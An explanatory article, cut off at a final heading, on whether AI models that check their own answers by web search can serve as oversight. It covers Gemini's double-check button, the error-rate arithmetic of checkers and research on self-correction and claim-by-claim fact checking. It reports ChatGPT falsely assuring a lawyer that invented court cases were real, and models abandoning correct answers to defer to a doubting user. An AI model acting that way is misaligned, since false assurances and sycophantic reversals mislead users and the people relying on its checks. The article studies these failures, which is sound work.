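# Can a Model That Checks Its Own Answers by Web Search Be Trusted as Oversight?

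## What a search-based self-check does and what oversight requires of it

In search-grounded self-verification, an AI system checks its own answer against pages from a web search and marks statements as supported or doubtful. Google released an early version to the public in September 2023, as a button in Bard, the chatbot it renamed Gemini a few months later. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Search can now validate responses from Bard*, clicking the "G" icon made Bard reread its response and assess whether anything on the web supported it. Some statements then turned green, some orange, and the rest stayed unmarked. Clicking a coloured statement showed what Google Search had found. The feature worked only in English at first and later in most languages.

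Oversight of an AI system means checking its output or conduct well enough to find failures and act on them. People do not have time to do that for every answer a chatbot gives, so a system that looked up its own statements and flagged the bad ones would take over much of the work. The problem is that the same model, or a system built on it, then both writes and checks the answers.

### Why the answers need checking

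Gemini runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely words. In October 2026, Google told website owners that such models do not retrieve facts and that their output may therefore contain inaccuracies, according to MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026). A false statement that a model presents as fact is commonly called a hallucination. Google also says in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent even how it works, including how it cites sources. If a user asks Gemini whether it has checked a statement, the reply is therefore another generated answer, which may also be false.

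One remedy for hallucination is retrieval, which Google also calls grounding. The system fetches documents relevant to the question and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The Decoder's *Google says GEO and AEO are a myth* explains that Google's AI search features pull pages from the existing search index and use specific information on them to generate an answer with links. The double-check button instead ran its search after the answer had been written.

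Any such check works on claims, which are statements in an answer that can each be true or false independently. A single sentence may contain several. "The Bob Marley Museum, in Kingston, opened in 1987" contains a true claim about the place and a false one about the year, which was 1986. The checker is the model or pipeline that does the checking, whether or not it also wrote the answer. It gives each claim a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough evidence.

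### What the colours meant

Google's colours did not correspond to those three verdicts. An older version of its help page, *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, defined green as meaning that Google Search had found content "likely similar to the statement". Similarity is a weaker relation than support. The sentence that gives 1987 for the museum and the sentence that gives 1986 differ by only one digit, but a checker has to treat that digit as decisive. Google gave no threshold for "likely". Green never meant that the statement was true, because even a perfect match shows only that somebody else has published the same thing, and that person may be wrong.

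Orange could mean either that Google Search had found content likely to differ from the statement or that it had found nothing relevant. A false date that every encyclopaedia contradicts and a true remark about a village whose history nobody has put online could therefore both be marked orange. Google supplied a link with an orange statement only "if available", so a careful user could guess from a missing link that the search had found nothing relevant.

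Unmarked text was even more ambiguous. Google said text could be unmarked because there was too little information to evaluate it or because it was not meant to convey a fact. Google did not explain how too little information differed from the "nothing relevant" that produced orange. The check also skipped certain content, such as code and tables, and did not run on responses that used extensions, the add-ons that connected the chatbot to services such as Gmail and Google Flights. Unmarked text could therefore be an opinion, a factual claim the checker could not settle, or content it had never examined.

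Google warned that a link beside a green statement was "not necessarily" what Gemini had used to write its response, and Search Engine Land reported the same caveat at the launch, so a reader could not use the link to trace where a statement came from. However, a page the model did not use is a somewhat better test of a statement than the page it came from, because checking a statement against its own source would not reveal an error in that source.

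Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples for AI products, lists the progress messages the user saw while the check ran: "Searching on Google", "Evaluating Gemini's statements", "Preparing results" and "Check completed". A pop-up explained the colours, but it opened only when the user clicked "Understand the results". Anyone who did not click had to infer what green meant from its usual associations.

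### What became of the button

Google appears to have retired the feature during 2026. In late May, its index of Gemini help articles still had an entry on viewing related sources and double-checking responses. By October, Google had cut double-checking from the title, and the page, now *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer mentioned a double-check or any colours. The late November index has only the shortened title. Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app list no removal up to the end of July. Google no longer explains how to use the button, though it may remain in some versions of the app.

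Only a Sources button remains, which opens a side panel of links. The links may lead to public websites, files the user has uploaded, or the user's own documents and emails. Google describes them as content related to parts of the response. Some responses have no links. The panel doesn't show whether a statement is correct, so the user has to open the pages and decide.

Google Search itself now runs its checks out of the user's sight, before a response appears, and shows links but no verdicts. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's new documentation on AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with search results, and AI Mode, the conversational version. The model receives extracts from ranked search results and may run further searches on different parts of the question. It then writes a response from what it found and links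 to pages that support the information, a step Google calls corroboration. The choice of links also depends on page layout and source diversity.

Such links do not guarantee that the source supports the claim. An analysis covered by Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, found that the cited sources did not support one in nine claims in AI Overviews. Google leaves the final check to people. In October it made the links more prominent so that users could check facts, according to Diaz (2026), in *Only the facts*. In *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to look up important information in more than one place and to ask the same question in several ways. It is stricter with publishers, saying they should "manually factcheck and review all AI-generated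 content" before they publish it, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*.

### How to measure a checker

When a checker either flags or passes each claim, three rates describe how well it works. The detection rate is the share of false claims that it flags. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that it passes, so these two rates add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a useless checker that flagged every claim would have a detection rate of 100%.

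In a hypothetical answer containing 100 claims, 10 are false. The checker flags 7 of the 10 false claims, so its detection rate is 70% and its false acceptance rate is 30%. It also flags 9 of the 90 true claims, so its false alarm rate is 10%.

The user does not see these rates, only 16 flagged claims and 84 passed ones. Of the flagged claims, 7 (44%) are false, so a reader who follows up every flag will find 7 real mistakes and waste 9 searches on true claims. Of the passed claims, 3 (3.6%) are false, compared with 10% of all claims before the check, so the check has removed most of the errors from the part of the answer that looks safe.

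Accuracy alone would hide all this. The checker judged 88 of the 100 claims correctly, catching 7 errors and passing 81 true claims. A checker that passed every claim would judge 90 correctly.

How often a flag is right also depends on how many of the claims are false. If p is the share of false claims, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). The share of passed claims that are false is p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)). The table uses the same checker as the example and varies only the share of false claims in the text, with results given per 1,000 claims.

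| False claims in the text | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 of 112 (12.5%) | 6 of 888 (0.7%) |
| 100 | 70 of 160 (44%) | 30 of 840 (3.6%) |
| 500 | 350 of 400 (87.5%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |

If the writer is very reliable, seven in eight flags are false alarms, and users may learn to ignore them. If it is very unreliable, a quarter of what passes the check is wrong. Users can't tell from the colour on the screen which of these situations they are in.

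A starting error rate of 10% is plausible. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* covers a study in which the company Oumi tested Google's search summaries on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions. The museum's wrong opening year comes from that test. The test scored whole answers rather than individual claims, so it does not measure the per-claim error rate in the example. Google disputes the result, saying that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for.

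Oumi also graded the answers with its own AI model, HallOumi, which can make mistakes. In the example, such mistakes would lead an evaluator who counted the checker's flags to report that 16% of the claims were false, when the true figure is 10%. Nothing suggests that HallOumi has the example's error rates, but any automated grader raises the same problem until people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

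When a checker can leave a claim unmarked as well as pass or flag it, its detection rate depends on how unmarked claims are counted. For example, if a checker using Google's colours marks 5 of 10 false claims orange (flagged) and 3 green (passed), and leaves 2 unmarked, its detection rate is 50% if unmarked claims count as passed and 70% if they count as flagged. The right choice depends on what readers do with unmarked text. Most published rates depend on a similar choice, and two checkers are comparable only if the same choice was made for both.

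### When a check counts as oversight

A checker can be useful without being good enough for oversight. The one in the example helps a reader who would otherwise have checked nothing. Oversight has to meet a higher standard because people stop examining whatever has passed. A check used for oversight should meet four tests: it catches the errors that matter, its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks, its sources are trustworthy, and the people who rely on it interpret its verdicts correctly.

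The detection rate counts all false claims equally, so a separate test is needed to show whether the checker catches the errors that matter. The 7 errors it caught could be misspelt names and slightly wrong dates, while the 3 it missed could include a wrong dose of a medicine. Coverage matters for the same reason. Google's double-check skipped tables, where a dose might well appear. A checker that works claim by claim also has nothing to check when the answer leaves out a warning.

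A check is worth more when the checker makes different mistakes from the writer and any earlier checker. Suppose the reader in the example runs a second check, with the same detection rate, on the 84 passed claims. If the second checker errs independently of the first, it will catch about two of the remaining three errors. If it misses the same errors as the first, it will catch none, and the reader will be more confident for no reason. Similarly, a false statement that is plausible enough for a model to write may also be plausible enough for it to pass. Search is supposed to prevent this by bringing in evidence from outside the model.

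That evidence is only as reliable as its source. The Decoder reports that Google's summary drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information for the museum's opening year. A checker that searched the web for "opened in 1987" could find whichever source had the wrong year. It would then work as Google defined it and mark the false claim green because it had found similar content.

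The last test is whether people interpret the results correctly. In a guide to the Bard version, the consumer site Techlicious said that green marks statements that online content supports, and that orange marks statements that differ from online content and may be inaccurate. The guide did not mention that orange could also mean the search had found nothing relevant. If a technology writer explaining the colours turned "similar" into "supports", ordinary users are unlikely to have done better. Microsoft says the double-check could reduce over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, but warns that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with a product's actual users.

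## What a model gains from rechecking its answer with and without outside evidence

In March 2023 a New York law firm filed a court document that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz wrote it on behalf of a passenger suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury. The judge, Castel (2023), recorded in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* that Schwartz had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case", referring to one of the decisions, and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

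Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May he suggested that the assurances had misled him, but in June he said he had asked only after the court raised doubts, and that the reply confirmed his suspicions. Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who signed the document and their firm.

Avianca's lawyers, the court and Schwartz all looked for Varghese outside ChatGPT and could not find it. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that the decision was not authentic. Schwartz discounted his own failed search because, he told the judge, he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to get.

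### Asking a model to think again

Schwartz's question was a crude form of intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside evidence or feedback. The usual procedure is to ask the model a question, prompt it to review its answer and report any problems, and then prompt it to answer again using that critique. Some versions skip the written critique and go straight to the revision.

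A model's critique of its own answer can fail because it draws on the same knowledge that produced the error. If the model has wrongly learned that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, it will check its answer against that year and find no problem. The critique can also make a correct answer worse, because asking the model to look for problems suggests that there are some.

The argument for rechecking anyway is that recognising an error may be easier than avoiding one. People often reread their writing and spot mistakes they missed while writing it. Whether this is true of a language model depends on the task, and the early experiments mostly did not support it.

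### The early experiments

Three works from 2023 and 2024 framed the debate. Newer models have replaced the ones they cover, but later research still uses their methods and distinctions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the three-step procedure for up to two rounds. They used GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts from memory). They ran GPT-3.5 on the full tests and GPT-4 on random samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

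| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

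After two rounds of rechecking, every score was lower than at the start. GPT-3.5 did worst on CommonSenseQA, where one round halved its score. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options looked relevant enough that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushed it towards one of them. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo, and all three lowered its scores.

The last column shows why earlier papers reported gains. Their programs compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising once it was right, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. Users have no answer key, so they can't stop the model's revisions this way.

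On CommonSenseQA, random guessing would have done almost as well under this rule as GPT-3.5's critiques and revisions, which raised its score to 89.7%. Each question has five options, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the questions wrong. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the other four options, and then from the last three if that failed, would find the right answer half the time. This would raise the score to 87.9%.

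*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had a model recheck its answers using Google. The model reasoned to an answer and then wrote search queries to test it. For each query, a program opened the top result and returned up to 400 characters of text. The model used this text to critique its answer and then correct it. The cycle ran at most three times and ended early if the answer stopped changing.

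For comparison, Gou and colleagues disconnected the search engine but kept the instructions the same, so the model had to make up the evidence itself. They tested both versions on 500 questions from each of three factual question sets. The table gives the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the answer key.

| ChatGPT's answer | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
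| Revised without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Revised with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

Search accounted for most of the improvement on all three sets. On TriviaQA, though, the gain was small, and taking the most common of ten answers did just as well without search (75.4%).

Even with search, revision turned some right answers wrong. The AmbigNQ score rose from 62.0% to 69.6% when Gou and colleagues used the answer key to revise only wrong answers. The difference is about 38 of the 500 answers, which were right until the model changed them.

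In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks just by being told to review their work. Self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, and could work after special training, which often took more than 100,000 examples. The main difficulty was producing a reliable critique, since models could usually fix an error once it had been reliably identified.

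The survey also describes a common unfair comparison, in which a system searches only when it checks its answer. Any improvement may then show only that search is useful, because the model could have searched before it answered. Bard's double-check also searched only after the answer was written. *CRITIC* includes a fairer test, in which ChatGPT searched while working out its first answer and again to check it. The second search raised the AmbigNQ score from 52.0% to 60.4% and the TriviaQA score from 63.7% to 75.5%, but the HotpotQA score fell from 39.1% to 37.9%. Checking by search can therefore help even when the model has already searched, though not on every kind of question.

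### How newer models respond to a challenge

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) put Schwartz's kind of question to four more recent models. Each model answered 200 maths and reasoning questions from the LiveBench test. The researchers replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same answer, with "You are wrong!" Neither reply included a hint or evidence, whereas the follow-up prompts tested by the digital-literacy researcher Mike Caulfield tell a model to look for evidence.

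| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Fixed / spoiled | Right after "You are wrong!" | Fixed / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 7 / 2 | 166 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6 / 72 | 114 | 11 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 10 / 9 | 49 | 11 / 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 12 / 6 | 77 | 18 / 14 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held steady when asked whether it was sure, but gave up 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong. The maths was the same both times, so these two models were reacting largely to the wording. Saadat and Nemzer suspect that training on human ratings has taught models to defer to users. Users could learn little from the reply when ChatGPT stood by a false answer in 2023, or when GPT-5.2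 dropped right ones.

Gemini 3 Pro was much steadier. It also got the highest score when the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, adding the rating to the score if the answer was right and subtracting it if wrong. Gemini scored 13,795, but with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, it would have scored 13,800 by saying "100" every time. Its score therefore does not show that it could tell which of its answers needed rechecking.

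*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is a larger study that tested review instructions without a doubting user, on 29 publicly downloadable models, some from 2024. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Revision also produced some very large gains. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones, raising its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%.

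Zhang separates two rates that a single accuracy figure combines. The recovery rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate, h, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, revision changes accuracy by (1 − a)r − ah. Revision therefore raises accuracy only when h is smaller than r(1 − a)/a.

This condition gets harder to meet as models improve. Suppose revision repairs 35% of wrong answers. A model that is right half the time gains as long as it spoils fewer than 35% of its right answers. A model that is right 90% of the time must spoil fewer than 3.9%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, shows the effect on GSM8K. Revision repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled only 31 of its 1,220 right ones, yet it ended with four fewer right answers than before. (A length limit had cut short about half of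 its reasoning, so it might do better without one.)

The two rates are related to, but not the same as, a checker's detection and false alarm rates. To repair an answer, a model has to notice the error and know what to put in its place. A checker that only flags doubtful claims can therefore be useful even if the same model would be bad at correcting them.

One remedy is to revise only the answers that look shaky. Zhang trained small programs, or selectors, to choose these answers using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision lost the entire gain. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the selector's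 training and test questions were separate.

### When checking is easier than answering

The strongest evidence for self-correction comes from tasks where the model can work out whether an answer is right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme example, the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only takes going through the formula. After one revision, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

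The same models gained much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, and the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 34.2% to 35.4%. Haiku switched away from 77% of the answers it had first got right, and Gemini from 27%, but each corrected slightly more wrong answers than it lost right ones. Haiku's first answers may have been little better than guesses, in which case its revisions were mostly new guesses.

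Arithmetic and code are also easy to check, because a model can redo a sum and a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *CRITIC*, ChatGPT solved GSM8K problems by writing short programs. Revising them raised its score from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could see the results of running them, and to 77.0% when it couldn't. ChatGPT could find many of its maths errors alone, whereas on the factual questions it had needed Google for most of the gain. The older text-davinci-003 gained from revising its programs only when it could see the results.

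*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice errors while they are still writing. A model began solving a maths problem, another model planted a mistake in its work, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued from there. The planted mistakes reduced the share of GSM8K problems solved from 96% to 89% for DeepSeek's R1, from 96% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 88% to 11% for the small Command R7B.

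R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer passed an automatic check. This training favours habits that lead to right answers, including going back over earlier steps. Asking the model separately to recheck its answer may then add little, because it has already done much of the checking. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason Gemini Pro gained less than weaker models.

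The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to find. In one example, Llama wrote that overtime was paid at 1.5 times the normal rate, then noticed that the problem said 1.2. Llama could find the right number in the question, which is rarely possible when checking a factual claim. The errors also came from another model, so the test would not reveal own-error dependence, a checker's tendency to accept its own wrong answers more often than other models'.

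More computing power can improve a self-check considerably. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each one up to 50 times. For each check, the model rewrote the solution as a formal proof and looked for errors. On 15 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, the model got 1 right with a single attempt, 4 when the most common of the 200 answers was chosen, and 8 when the answer that did best in the checks was chosen. On one problem, only 1 of the 200 solutions was right, and 124 gave the same wrong answer. The checks gave the right solution a score of 98% and the common wrong answer 36%.

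The full procedure would have cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time, but screening out weak solutions early cut this to about $200. Models judged solutions poorly without this effort. Zhao and colleagues collected hard cases from their experiments and simply asked other models whether each solution was right. GPT-4o detected 31% of the wrong solutions and wrongly flagged 23.5% of the right ones. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview detected 69% of the wrong solutions and flagged none of the right ones.

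### When the model does not know the fact

Factual recall is different because there is often nothing to work out. Reasoning about the name "Bob Marley Museum" will not produce the year 1986. A model that never learned the year can only guess, and one that learned the wrong year will probably repeat it.

Thinking for longer can still help a model retrieve something it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that are missing from a model from facts that are there but hard to reach. It reports that thinking mainly helps with facts that are hard to reach, as when recalling details of a band's early years brings back the name of a club where it played.

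A model can also infer a fact it has not stored. In an example from the same paper, the model infers the right answer, the Boardwalk, from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. The same reasoning would make the Boardwalk a plausible answer for a Manchester band that never played there. A checker that reasoned this way could pass a false claim because it fits the other facts the model has stored.

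Simply telling a model to think brings small gains. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models that answered from memory. For most of them, extra thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers. GPT-5 mini even gave more false answers when it thought for longer, largely because it attempted more questions.

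*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives the most favourable results. It counts a question as solved if at least one of many attempts is right, and by that measure reasoning let the model recall substantially more facts. But a user who sees one right year among several wrong ones still has to know which to believe. In maths, the model can check each candidate by going through the working, but the museum's opening year has no working to check, so the model needs a source that records the date.

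## How an answer is split into claims and checked one by one

Checking the museum's opening year takes one search, but a paragraph about a person may contain a dozen facts, some right and some wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported pieces. A single verdict on a whole sentence would hide that mixture, so most checkers split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each claim and then combine the verdicts.

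### Five errors in a short biography

The engineer, bridges and medal in this biography are imaginary. Each sentence states or implies one falsehood, and the rest of it is true.

| Sentence | What really happened |
|---|---|
| Edda Quillan was a Scottish engineer, born in 1921. | Her birth year was 1912. |
| Her first major work, the steel Strathan Bridge, opened in 1958. | The bridge was concrete. |
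| She resigned from her firm in 1959 after inspectors found cracks in the bridge. | She left for a better job, and the cracks had nothing to do with it. |
| She later built the Dunmore Bridge to the same plan, and it won the Carrick Medal in 1964. | The Strathan Bridge won the medal that year. |
| Sadly, none of her bridges survives. | The Dunmore Bridge is still standing. |

The checker first has a language model list the answer's claims. Suppose the model lists eleven of the twelve. It splits the second sentence into only two claims, that the Strathan Bridge was Quillan's first major work and that it opened in 1958. It drops the word "steel", so no later step will check that detail. The third sentence becomes the claims that Quillan resigned in 1959 and that inspectors had found cracks in the bridge. Both are true, but the sentence also falsely suggests that she resigned because of the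 cracks. Neither claim mentions a reason, so that suggestion isn't checked either.

Next, the model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It won the Carrick Medal in 1964" needs a name in place of "it". In the biography, "it" refers to the Dunmore Bridge, but the model picks the Strathan Bridge and so turns a false claim into a true one. Skipping this step, however, can leave a claim impossible to check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't identify the film.

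The checker then drops whatever it cannot check, such as opinions. It also drops "Sadly, none of her bridges survives" because the sentence sounds like a lament, even though it contains a false claim. Some checkers also drop claims that look irrelevant to the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues left that filter out of their checker, partly because earlier research had found that it removed relevant facts.

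Ten claims remain, and only the birth year is false. The wording of the query can affect what the checker finds. Searching for "Edda Quillan born 1921" could bring up a namesake born that year. Suppose the checker instead asks "When was Edda Quillan born?", which does not suggest an answer, and finds an obituary that gives 1912. It could still misread the obituary, but here it reads it correctly and marks the claim as refuted.

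Finally, the checker combines its verdicts. It found support for nine of the ten claims, so the biography scores 90%. A careful reader who included the missing claims and the false suggestion would count 13 claims, of which 8 (62%) are true. The checker caught one of the five errors. It had already missed the other four before it ran any searches, so a better search engine would not have helped.

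### How the method developed

The early system in *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) had a model write questions about a passage instead of listing its claims. The model did this three times to cover more of the passage. For each question, the system took five pages from Google Search, cut them into four-sentence extracts and kept the most relevant extract. The model then compared that extract with the passage and edited the passage if they disagreed. In one of the examples used to teach the model its task, a passage said that airflow switches between the nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. An article gave about two hours, so the correction changed only that figure.

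Gao and colleagues mostly avoided calling this fact-checking, because a statement that matches a source can still be false. They also measured how much of the original passage survived, since an editor could get perfect support by replacing every passage with a copied web page.

FActScore splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and measures the percentage that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues hired freelancers to check biographies of 183 people against English Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Like a detection rate, the score gives every fact equal weight. It also assumes that the source does not contradict itself and that whether it supports a fact is never open to dispute.

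Checking a biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues built automatic checkers. The best came within two percentage points of the human score, but opposite mistakes cancel out in that score. A checker that wrongly passed 50 facts and wrongly rejected 50 others would still match the human score exactly. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the smaller model they tried, but most of its mistakes were to pass unsupported facts. When it checked its own biographies using Wikipedia passages, it gave them a score of 65.1%, while the human score was 58.3%.

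*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that checks answers without search. A model writes a draft, plans questions about the facts in it, answers them from memory and revises the draft. Most importantly, the model answers each question without the draft in its context, because a model tends to repeat its own mistake when the mistake is in its context.

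On biographies by Llama 65B, the method raised the FActScore from 55.9% to 60.8% when the model could see its draft while answering the checking questions, and to 63.7% when it answered each question separately. An extra step that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4%. The biographies also became shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. By a rough calculation from these figures, supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

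Chain-of-Verification worked without outside evidence because the model's answers were more accurate when it was asked about facts one at a time. When Llama listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those people correctly. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones, since ChatGPT tended to answer yes whether or not the fact in the question was correct. For very rare facts, Perplexity's search still did better than Chain-of-Verification.

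*Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which brought claim splitting and web search together. SAFE splits an answer into facts, rewrites each to stand alone, and drops the irrelevant ones. It then sends Google up to five queries about each remaining fact before giving a verdict. Checking one fact can take 13 calls to a model or a search engine.

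### Precision and F1 at K

Two scores are calculated from SAFE's verdicts. One is factual precision, S / (S + N), where S is the number of supported facts in an answer and N is the number of unsupported ones. This score has a loophole, because an answer consisting of one true fact scores 100%. Longer answers also tend to score lower. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that the precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500.

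Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of how much an answer tells the reader. Nobody can list every fact that an ideal answer would contain, so they chose a number, K, of supported facts beyond which extra ones earn no more credit. Recall at K is S / K, up to a maximum of 100%. F1 at K combines the two:

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If no fact is supported, F1 at K is zero.

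The checker found nine supported claims and one unsupported claim in Quillan's biography, so precision is 90%. If K is 15, recall is 9 / 15, or 60%, and F1 at K is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 72%. If K is 9, recall is 100% and F1 at K is 95%. Scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same K. *VERISCORE* (2024), which describes a later checker, sets K to the median number of facts in all the answers on a subject.

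Errors that the checker missed don't lower either score. The mistake about the medal even raises both, because the checker counted it as a supported claim. Recall at K also doesn't measure whether the answer contains the facts that matter. Min and colleagues describe an accurate passage about Mary I of England that leaves out how she got back into the line of succession. Any other true fact about Mary would raise recall as much as that explanation.

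### What agreement with crowd workers shows

SAFE's verdicts matched those of human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It was also about 20 times cheaper than the raters, and its developers called this kind of performance superhuman.

SAFE and the raters disagreed on 28% of the facts. If SAFE was wrong in 24% of those cases, it was wrong on at least 6.7% of all facts, so its accuracy was at most about 93%, and the raters' was at most about 79%. Both would be lower if SAFE and the raters sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict, and an audit of disagreements cannot measure how often that happened.

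According to VentureBeat, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" here might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The raters' verdicts came from the FActScore data, for which Min and colleagues had told freelancers to judge by English Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web. SAFE may therefore have been right in some disagreements because it had more evidence rather than better judgment. The comparison supports using SAFE in place of that kind of rater, but it does not show how SAFE compares with a professional fact-checker.

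Zhao, Liu and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which three people could use the entire internet to check 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority of the three on 84.5% of the facts, and an automatic version of FActScore agreed on 70.0%. The researchers' own checker, BAFE, agreed on 89.3%. BAFE looks at a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only for facts the page does not support. The researchers also found that SAFE's five searches per fact often returned the same results, and that extra results could distract the model.

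SAFE cost $0.49 per answer in this test, about an eighth of the $4 that Min and colleagues had paid for human checking. This was a smaller saving than Google DeepMind reported. When SAFE ran one step at a time, it took 28 minutes per answer, which is far too slow for a check that chatbot users start by clicking a button.

Like any accuracy figure, agreement with raters can also be misleading, because a checker that passes every claim scores well when most of the claims are true. Agreement is useful for judging oversight only when it is measured separately for true and false claims.

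### Fewer searches with EAVer

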